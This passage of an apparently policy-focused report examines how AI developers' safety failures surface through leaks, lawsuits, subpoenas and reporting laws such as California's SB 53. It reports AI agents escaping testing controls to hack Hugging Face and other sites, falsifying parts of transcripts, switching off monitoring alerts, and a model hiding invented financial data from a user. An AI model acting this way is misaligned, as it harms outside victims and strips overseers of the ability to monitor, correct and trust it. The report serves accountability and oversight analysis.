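xAI gave more detail in April 2026, when Senator Chuck Grassley asked about its reporting. Fernández (2026), the company's head of government affairs for the Americas, replied that xAI had filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 so far in 2026. The increase from zero is enormous, but it is hard to say how much the leak contributed. Reports were rising sharply across the industry well before the story. NCMEC received over 440,000 involving generative AI in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 6,000 in the same months of 2024. xAI's annual total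 also doesn't show how many reports it filed before September.

Even a large number of reports may not help the police much. In late 2025 NCMEC told xAI that its reports lacked useful details, and by January 10 the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more complete information. Grassley (2026) wrote that NCMEC thought xAI had improved but still had more to do. The workers' accounts had raised the question of whether xAI reported abuse at all, but only NCMEC, which received the reports, could judge whether they were useful.

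### Shortened testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its most powerful models from months to days. According to AIWI, its sources were eight people familiar with the testing, including one who was testing o3, a model OpenAI was about to release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* recounts that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. A week-long test would have missed some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, which testers said had emerged only after two months.

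The sources also made two technical complaints, summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI sometimes tested an intermediate version of a model and then kept developing it before release. It had also promised to give models extra training on dangerous tasks, such as biological weapons work, to see how harmful a determined user could make them, but had done this only with older, less capable models.

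OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The main disagreement, over whether better tools had made up for the shorter testing time, remained unresolved.

Within days, a named outside tester provided supporting evidence. METR published its evaluation of o3 on April 16 and said it had done the work "in a relatively short time" with only simple software to help the model act, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Before the leak, METR had disclosed that it received access to an earlier model, GPT-4.5, only a week before release, so the short deadlines were not entirely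 secret. The new information in the leak was that other testers faced them too and that at least one thought they were reckless.

METR confirmed that it had little time, but its statement did not show that OpenAI had missed a particular danger. The case is a weaker example of a concealed failure than Meta's rules because the sources described a worse process, not a known harm.

There is little sign that the story changed OpenAI's practice. OpenAI released o3 under a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks, but the release came so soon after the story that the leak probably did not prompt the revision. Before the Hugging Face attack in 2026, two employees complained about weak monitoring, and executives reportedly still answered that tests had to move fast.

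### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI flagged the conversations for human review, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but judged that the case did not meet its standard for telling the police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

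On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, allegedly killed two relatives and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying at the scene. At least 25 others were wounded. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack. The newspaper revealed the June debate later that month.

Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, told OpenAI that if it did not make changes quickly, the government would. In April, Altman published a letter saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities, according to *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". He had earlier proposed a national rule on when AI companies must report a user. Lawsuits over the shooting followed.

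The leak came within two weeks of the shooting, which suggests that the deaths prompted it. If a leak had been equally likely on any day since the debate, the chance of it falling in those two weeks would have been about 6% (14 days out of roughly 250). Employees who had lost the argument in June had a much stronger reason to speak in February. But journalists also had a reason to look for people who knew about the suspect, and more OpenAI staff probably learned of the debate once the company began helping the police. Someone might even have mentioned it to a reporter in 2025, when a banned account would have had little news value.

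Employees also had a respectable reason not to go to a newspaper before the attack. Doing so in June would have exposed the private conversations of someone who might never hurt anyone. Telling the police would have intruded less on the user's privacy and had a better chance of preventing the attack. The case is also weak evidence of how good OpenAI's reporting threshold was. If the company had decided not to report 1,000 similar accounts, and one of those users had later killed people, the public would probably have heard only about that one.

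Eight people discussed OpenAI's shortened testing with the Financial Times when nobody had linked it to a death or injury. The practice was continuing, many people knew about it and some hoped to change it, whereas the June decision concerned one user and seemed to be over. Changes inside a company can also prompt people to talk. According to Tangermann, xAI laid off 500 workers, including some in charge of labelling data, in the same month that its workers' accounts appeared. Former employees can no longer lose their jobs there for talking, though some may have a grudge.

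### How companies look for leakers

Companies keep records of who can open which files, which can help their security staff trace the source of a published story. OpenAI reportedly puts news articles into a special version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, emails and Slack messages. The tool suggests which files or conversations contained the published information and shows who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* attributes this to a report in The Information, which relied on one anonymous source. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The company has also advertised for investigators to detect insider threats by "correlating data from various sources", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers*.

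Comparing records of who opened which files can quickly narrow the search for a leaker. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and a story contains details from two files, each of which 50 people have opened. If the two groups are unrelated, about two or three people will have opened both (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5). In practice, colleagues on the same project read many of the same files, so the list would be longer. If the leaker heard the details in conversation, the list could contain only innocent people.

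Searches like this weaken the evidence that reaches the public. Exact wording and dates help readers check a story, but they also help the company find the source. A careful reporter may leave them out, and the company can then dismiss the story as vague. Reporters could quote Meta's chatbot rules with less of this risk because the document was long and its users included contractors, so a quotation could probably have come from many people.

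Employees' fear of a search may also matter more than how accurate the search is. They don't know how well OpenAI's tool works. They also have reason to think the company takes leaks seriously, because its security team asked three researchers to unlock their phones in September 2026. OpenAI has some legitimate reason for concern, since the same methods could catch someone selling its models' designs to a competitor.

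### What rarely leaks

The three leaks in AIWI's list that exposed safety failures were all easy to explain. Readers could understand a rule about children, a request for abuse images or a cut in testing time from six months to a few days without knowing how a chatbot works. The harder parts of the testing story attracted less attention. To check OpenAI's claim that its intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final models, a reporter would need both versions and someone qualified to compare them.

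A leaked transcript would often be hard to interpret too. Anthropic's own staff at first misjudged their models' break-ins, and a journalist with one transcript and no technical help might mistake an ordinary test for an escape. The few employees who could explain the transcript would also be the first people the company suspected of leaking it.

Staff may also not recognise that a technical problem is worth leaking. The message board that OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 probably looked like a nuisance in a test until agents used it to organise an attack.

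Leaks can't reveal a failure that nobody at the company has noticed. Before August, even a reporter with a source on the team that ran Anthropic's January test would have learned nothing about the break-in.

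## What courts and subpoenas have forced out

Journalists can only ask a company for its records, but a court can order the company to hand them over, and a state attorney general can subpoena them before suing anyone. California subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026, was dissatisfied with the response and went to court.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving its agents. The state alleges that the company tested models without enough monitoring despite knowing they were dangerous, and misled the public about its precautions. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing.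 The state makes all these allegations "based on information and belief", which means it does not claim to know the facts first-hand. No court has ruled on them.

The complaint's introduction gives the total without defining what counts as a loss of control. Bonta's press release describes the attack on Hugging Face as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", but Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, notes that the complaint describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. The total also depends on what the state treats as one incident. It counts the attack on Hugging Face once, although about 700 agents took part.

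Rijo reports that, by the state's count, OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public. "Over 80" means at least 81, so that is at most a third (27 ÷ 81). Bonta's office had served a subpoena on the company around October 1, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The 27 include anything OpenAI disclosed between the subpoena and the lawsuit, so the share that was public before the subpoena was at most a third and probably smaller.

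This fraction is the share of the incidents OpenAI reported to the state that it had also made public. It is not a detection rate, because it leaves out any failures not yet found in the company's logs. If OpenAI's searches had missed as many incidents as they found, the public would have known about only a sixth of the total. The fraction also doesn't show how many of the incidents that weren't public OpenAI had concealed. Its resemblance to the estimate that a third of corporate frauds come to light is a coincidence.

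The two counts may not cover the same kind of event. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, contains the company's first six reports of unexpected model behaviour and a policy for disclosing more. An incident does not have to cause harm to qualify under that policy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. One of the six reports describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user, which isn't obviously a loss of control. If the 27 include cases like this one, the public knew about fewer than 27 of the 80.

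In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including a break-in at the software library RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public.

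OpenAI denies stonewalling the state. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to an agent that hacked an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. In a statement to the Associated Press, Pusateri also listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing its own technical report and the independent one (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

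California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Both sides could be telling the truth, because a company can hold many briefings without handing over any transcripts. The people it briefs then have to take its word for what the transcripts contain. Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

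The documents that California's suit against OpenAI could bring out may matter more than the fines. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the fines would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled, and the state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened.

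### Between the subpoena and the trial

A company must stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit or an investigation, a duty called a legal hold. On August 3, thirteen days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general asked the company in a letter to preserve 11 categories of material. These included records of earlier intrusions, notes that agents had apparently left for future versions of themselves, and any complaints or recommendations about safeguards. They warned of penalties if OpenAI failed to preserve the material. OpenAI promised to send the attorneys general a technical report after finishing its review, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

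A letter like this does not entitle the officials who send it to read anything. It also does little to protect evidence of a failure that nobody has noticed. Staff wouldn't know which transcript recorded an undetected break-in, for example, so they would have to keep everything.

A subpoena demands the records themselves. Alabama's attorney general announced one three weeks after the letter (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Subpoenas can be very broad. In June, before the attack, 42 attorneys general had demanded OpenAI's documents on subjects from advertising and health data to its models' tendency to flatter users, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). But the company can object or answer narrowly, and the officials may then have to ask a judge to enforce the demand.

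Investigators also usually keep the answers confidential. The public knows about the 80 incidents because California sued and put the number in its complaint. If the state had received the same admission but settled quietly or dropped the investigation, the number might still be confidential.

In a lawsuit, discovery lets each side demand documents, send written questions the other must answer under oath, and interview witnesses under oath before trial. A judge can refuse requests that are irrelevant or too burdensome. The company normally searches its own files, so plaintiffs depend on it to search properly, and they can easily fail to ask for a record they don't know exists.

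The company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, a protection that tobacco companies stretched to cover scientific research. Sending a transcript to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged, but the lawyer's analysis of it is often privileged. Companies commonly have lawyers direct the inquiry after a serious incident, so plaintiffs may get the raw files without the explanation. This could seriously handicap plaintiffs working from AI transcripts, since Anthropic's own staff misjudged theirs the first time.

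Much of what the parties hand over stays out of public view. Under a protective order, only certain people, such as the lawyers and their experts, may see sensitive documents, and they may use them only for that case. A judge can also seal documents filed with the court. These restrictions are often justified, since the files may contain trade secrets or strangers' private conversations. But they could also bar a plaintiff's lawyer who found an unrelated safety failure in the files from telling anyone about it.

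The penalty a company faces for losing evidence depends heavily on its motives. If it failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records and they can't be replaced, a federal judge can order it to make up for the damage. A court must find that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence before imposing the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost records were unfavourable or deciding the case against the company outright. State courts, where California is suing, have their own rules.

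OpenAI reported in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. If an agent prevented a log from recording an incident, the company could argue in court that no person had intended the gap. It is unclear how a judge would respond, but the judge might reasonably ask why the company had let its agents control the log.

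Most civil cases settle before trial, and protective orders often require the side that received documents to return or destroy them afterwards. Myrow, who covers lawsuits against technology companies, says the suits can reveal a lot about what goes on inside those companies if they don't settle first. The tobacco settlements were unusual because they required the companies to keep their files open to the public. A settlement with OpenAI could include a similar term, but California would have to insist on it.

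### The crash data Tesla said it did not have

A plaintiff has much less evidence when the company says the record doesn't exist. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla and asked for the data the car had collected about the crash, but Tesla said it did not have a key part of that data.

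The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs got the data anyway by hiring a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer. The computer's memory also showed that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. A lawyer for the company called its handling of the data clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything. By the lawyer's account, the file was closer to an unread record than a concealed one. The difference would not have been visible to the plaintiffs, because Tesla was telling them in either case that it had nothing to hand over.

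On August 1, 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and the driver 67%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer. If it had accepted, the plaintiffs would not have presented their evidence at a trial, and Tesla would have paid about a quarter of the eventual award. Within weeks of the verdict, Tesla settled two other lawsuits over crashes involving Autopilot on confidential terms.

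Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial.

The plaintiffs could disprove Tesla's answer because the wrecked car held a second copy of the data, outside the company's control. An AI agent running on a developer's servers may leave traces on the systems it attacks, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But if it stays inside the developer's network, the developer may hold every copy of the data. The closest substitute for an outside copy is a second set of records, such as computing bills, which could at least show that a test took place.

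### Conversations that users can copy

People who use a chatbot can usually read and copy their conversations, so they can show what it told them without the developer's permission. Matthew and Maria Raine found their son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT on his phone after he died by suicide at 16. They sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death, according to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. Their complaint quotes ChatGPT urging him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family, according to Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death* (2025). Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, also quotes the chatbot's messages from that day in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

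These plaintiffs could begin with evidence that victims of most corporate failures spend years trying to get. But their copies of the conversations can't show what OpenAI knew. Only the company's records could show whether its systems flagged the conversations, whether a person read them, what earlier tests had found, or how many other users had received similar replies. Those facts matter in court because the families accuse OpenAI of designing and releasing a dangerous product, and one bad conversation might be a rare accident.

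OpenAI denies wrongdoing in the Raine case. In November 2025 it said that the family had quoted the conversations selectively and that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The seal protects the family's privacy, but the public has only each side's excerpts and can't judge which are more representative.

Other people's conversations are much harder to obtain. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced its work for ordinary users. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete, including conversations users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its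 privacy promises to people not involved in the case. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A more senior judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. The newspaper's lawyers can examine these conversations, but a protective order keeps them from the public.

A sample that large is excellent for studying common behaviour. If ChatGPT did something once in every 100,000 conversations, about 200 examples should appear among 20 million. But the sample could easily miss a failure that had happened only a few times, as could the samples that Anthropic's monitors check.

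A victim's family may have no copy of the conversations if somebody else was using the chatbot. In August 2025 a Connecticut man killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, relying on parts of the conversations he had posted online, and said the company had refused to provide the rest.

The victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting were in a similar position, because the suspect was dead and OpenAI held the account. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (News, 2026) reports that British Columbia has sued the company for allegedly failing to report the violent conversations. The leak to The Wall Street Journal gives the province an unusual advantage, because its lawyers know that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, and roughly when. The lawyers can ask for the messages, any written risk assessment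 and the names of the managers who decided.

The province could also ask how OpenAI treated other accounts it flagged for violence. If a judge agreed this was relevant, the records could show how many users the company decided not to report and how many of them later hurt someone. Those figures would make it possible to judge OpenAI's threshold for reporting users fairly, which can't be done from a single case.

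| Case | What the plaintiffs could get for themselves | What they needed from the company |
|---|---|---|
| California | OpenAI's published reports and accounts from victims of the attacks | Transcripts and details of the other incidents |
| Benavides | Data on the car's computer | The copy on Tesla's servers |
| Raine | The conversations on Adam's phone | What OpenAI knew about the risk |
| New York Times | Answers to its own test prompts | Other users' conversations |
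| Tumbler Ridge | Press accounts of the staff debate | The suspect's conversations and the record of the decision |

### How companies use discovery

Companies can use discovery too, sometimes against people who are not part of the lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its original charitable purpose. OpenAI suspected that Musk was backing some of its critics, and in 2025 it sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits. Tyler Johnston, founder of one of them, The Midas Project, says the company asked for the name of every former employee the group had spoken to and what the group had said to them (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*). Johnston says the group had never taken money from Musk, and that insurers refused to cover it after news of the subpoena spread.

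OpenAI was entitled to look for evidence that its opponent was paying for a campaign against it. But a list of former employees who talk to watchdogs would also identify possible whistleblowers. A group that receives such a demand can ask a judge to narrow it, but a small charity may not be able to afford to. Insiders who hear about these subpoenas might reasonably decide that they can't rely on an advocacy group's promise of confidentiality.

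The same lawsuit forced out some of OpenAI's own secrets. California's complaint quotes a 2017 line about the appeal of becoming a for-profit business from the private journal of Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders. The journal became public through Musk's case. A leaker might copy a policy document or a Slack conversation but would be very unlikely to have an executive's journal. During the trial in spring 2026, a coalition of more than 50 organisations cited the new evidence when it asked Bonta to reopen an agreement that had let OpenAI restructure, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

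That evidence concerned money and control of the company, and included little about how its models fail. It emerged because one of the richest people in the world had a grievance about those matters. People with less money can share the work of suing. California's courts have grouped several suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding. A suit by Allan Brooks, a Canadian who says ChatGPT drew him into a delusion, joined it in February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law. Plaintiffs in a coordinated proceeding can usually rely on one set of documents and interviews, so the company can't wear them down one at a time as easily as tobacco companies once did.

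### Which failures reach a court

Private plaintiffs generally need standing, meaning a harm of their own that a court can remedy. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the two laws behind the state's suit, they must have lost money or property, but the attorney general doesn't need to show such a loss. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest law non-profit has brought its own case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The non-profit may have to show that it has standing. Hugging Face itself was clearly injured, but it might prefer to keep good relations with a large AI developer rather than sue.

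Lawsuits are slow and usually begin after somebody has been hurt. In the Tesla case, about five years passed between the crash and the recovery of the data, and another year passed before the verdict. An AI developer could replace its models many times in that period. California is trying to act earlier by asking a judge to order safer testing before an agent damages a hospital or a power grid, but it sued only after the attack on Hugging Face had shown that the danger was real.

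Courts can expose failures that nobody at the company has noticed, which whistleblowers and leakers cannot do. During discovery, a judge can give a plaintiff's experts access to logs that no employee has read. The plaintiff would first have to convince the judge that searching those logs was relevant to the case, which is easiest when the failure has an identifiable victim. If an agent escaped from a test but never left OpenAI's own network, no outsider would have a reason to sue, and probably only a public authority would ever ask for the transcript.

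## Whether compulsory reporting makes concealment harder

A law can require a developer to tell the authorities about a failure that nobody outside the company suspects, so exposure doesn't depend on a leak, a victim or a lawsuit. But the developer usually decides whether the law applies to a particular failure, because nobody else has seen the evidence.

### How the duties compare

A reporting law specifies which events a company must report. The company decides whether an event qualifies and, if it does, must tell a named authority by a deadline. The law also determines how much the public learns and what happens to a company that doesn't report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, also considers what the authority does with the reports.

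The California column below is based on AGORA's unofficial copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York column is based on Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the RAISE Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act, models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
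| Trigger | A critical safety incident | The same | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
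| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets the EU's deadline in days. Companies that sign it promise to file a first report within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved in an incident, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the rules that define those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

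### Whether the Hugging Face attack counted

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the American definition on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois all use this definition, so its gaps apply in all three states.

The definition covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. In the first, someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The attack injured nobody and did little known financial damage, so it fits none of these three. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not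 have to report the theft unless it caused one of these harms.

The fourth kind of incident requires no harm. The model must deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and must do so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. The incident must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The case for deception strengthened in August, when METR reported that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. The second condition is probably met as well, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, not to make agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes this kind of test, but the exclusion is narrower than that.

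The third condition is the hardest to meet, and a court could reasonably decide either way. The break-in exposed some credentials and code, which is far less harmful than 50 deaths. But the Act lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of its dangers, and this was the first known attack of its kind on an uninvolved company.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) decided that the attack did not qualify. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, said so at a legislative hearing on August 10 but did not explain which condition the attack failed to meet, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their findings. The legislature's briefing for the hearing, California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*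 (2026), describes the law as covering only death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits the fourth kind of incident, the only one the attack could have matched.

A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is sensible, because a state office does not need a report of every stolen password. But it is hard to see what the fourth category is for if it excludes an attack by hundreds of agents that had escaped their developer's control.

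State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047 did not require deception or an injury, so the attack would have qualified more easily. But it did require an incident to have demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could also have disputed whether the attack did so.

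### When the clock starts

California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. The Act doesn't define discovery, and no provision starts the period on the day a competent company should have noticed. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August, so even if it had been a reportable incident, the company would have had until late August or September to report it.

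The date is harder to choose for OpenAI, because its staff saw parts of the problem weeks before they understood it. The table assumes the agents' conduct was reportable and shows how the choice of date would change the deadline. New York's limit was not in force but is a useful comparison.

| Possible date of discovery | California's deadline | Deadline under a 72-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26: staff notice the message board and some internet access | About June 10 | About May 29 |
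| June 27: alert about scanning of the internal network | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5: signs that someone controls the Artifactory server | July 20 | July 8 |
| July 20: responders connect OpenAI's agents to the breach | August 4 | July 23 |

The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Under a 72-hour rule, the state would have received a report before July 11 if discovery is counted from any of the first three dates. Under California's rule, it would have received one by then only if discovery is counted from the earliest. If discovery is counted from July 20, neither deadline would have helped much, because OpenAI told the public the next day.

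OpenAI would presumably argue for a late date. According to the California Department of Justice, the company claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The company may also need time to decide what it has discovered. At the August 10 hearing, three weeks after OpenAI had linked its agents to the breach, its representative said he could not yet classify the incident legally. If the reporting period starts only when a company reaches a legal conclusion, a slow investigation could postpone the deadline indefinitely.

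Federal medical privacy rules address this problem by treating a breach of patients' records as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known of it with reasonable diligence. Adding the same wording to SB 53 would give developers a reason to read their logs.

### What California has received

SB 53 had been in force for seven months at the time of the hearing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through the state's portal. Snow said the office was sharing information with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not give a number. He had already acknowledged that the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came to light through voluntary disclosure rather than the reporting law. Bauer-Kahan thought the state would probably learn more from OpenAI's planned report on the attack than from SB 53.

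Cal OES must publish anonymised totals once a year, with the first set due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious had happened, that serious events had fallen outside the definition, or that companies had not reported them. Few developers were covered at first, so if the state described an incident in any detail, readers could probably guess which company was involved. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI.

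There is little sign so far that the law has made companies more open. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information about an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. The company published one in September 2026, eight months after SB 53 took effect but two months after the attack, so the attack and the attention it drew are the more likely cause.

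### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own security controls.

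The change would close a gap, since the attack on Hugging Face plainly fits OpenAI's description, as do Anthropic's break-ins, at least those that exposed private data. But the wording covers only harm to a third party. It would leave out the agents' July 19 attack on OpenAI's own computers, and possibly their takeover of a dormant German wiki if the site held nothing confidential. The published request is also for monitoring, with no stated requirement that developers report what they find, so a company could comply with a monitoring rule and still keep the results to itself.

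Anthropic's representative at the August hearing described a different gap. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, and one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model.

### What Cruise left out

A reporting duty can work even when a company gives a misleading account, as it did with Cruise. A federal order required Cruise to report serious crashes within a day and to update the report after ten days. Cruise's written reports on the crash of October 2, 2023 omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

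Cruise also answered to two California agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission. Its staff met DMV officials the day after the crash. The DMV later said that the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the complete video and received it on October 13. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The Public Utilities Commission did not receive the full video until October 19.

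The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, found that the employees who met regulators already knew about the dragging. They had planned to rely on the video to show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that the employees had set out to deceive anyone. Even with the video interrupted, the employees could have described the dragging aloud, and the company could have put it in the written reports.

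Cruise paid about $2.1 million in total, with $1.5 million going to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 to settle the criminal case and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission. That was a small sum for a subsidiary on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days of the suspension, and General Motors gave up on its robotaxi business in December 2024.

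The reporting duty exposed the omission because the regulators had other evidence. Emergency workers had responded to the crash, so Cruise could not deny it. The car had recorded it, three agencies could compare what Cruise had told them, and the DMV could demand the full video because Cruise needed its permission to operate.

SB 53 provides much less of this support. A failure inside a private test may have no outside witness, and the Act does not require developers to keep the transcripts of an incident, although they must keep the full versions of any published safety documents they redact for five years. Cal OES can review incident reports, but the Act gives it no express power to demand the underlying records. The Attorney General can subpoena them if there is reason to suspect that a report is incomplete. Developers do not need a permit to train models in California, so the state has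 nothing comparable to suspend.

A failure like Cruise's to correct its first report might not breach SB 53's reporting rule. A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", but it doesn't have to. The Act separately forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would cover some omissions, but that ban doesn't apply to statements made reasonably and in good faith.

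### How often companies obey a reporting law

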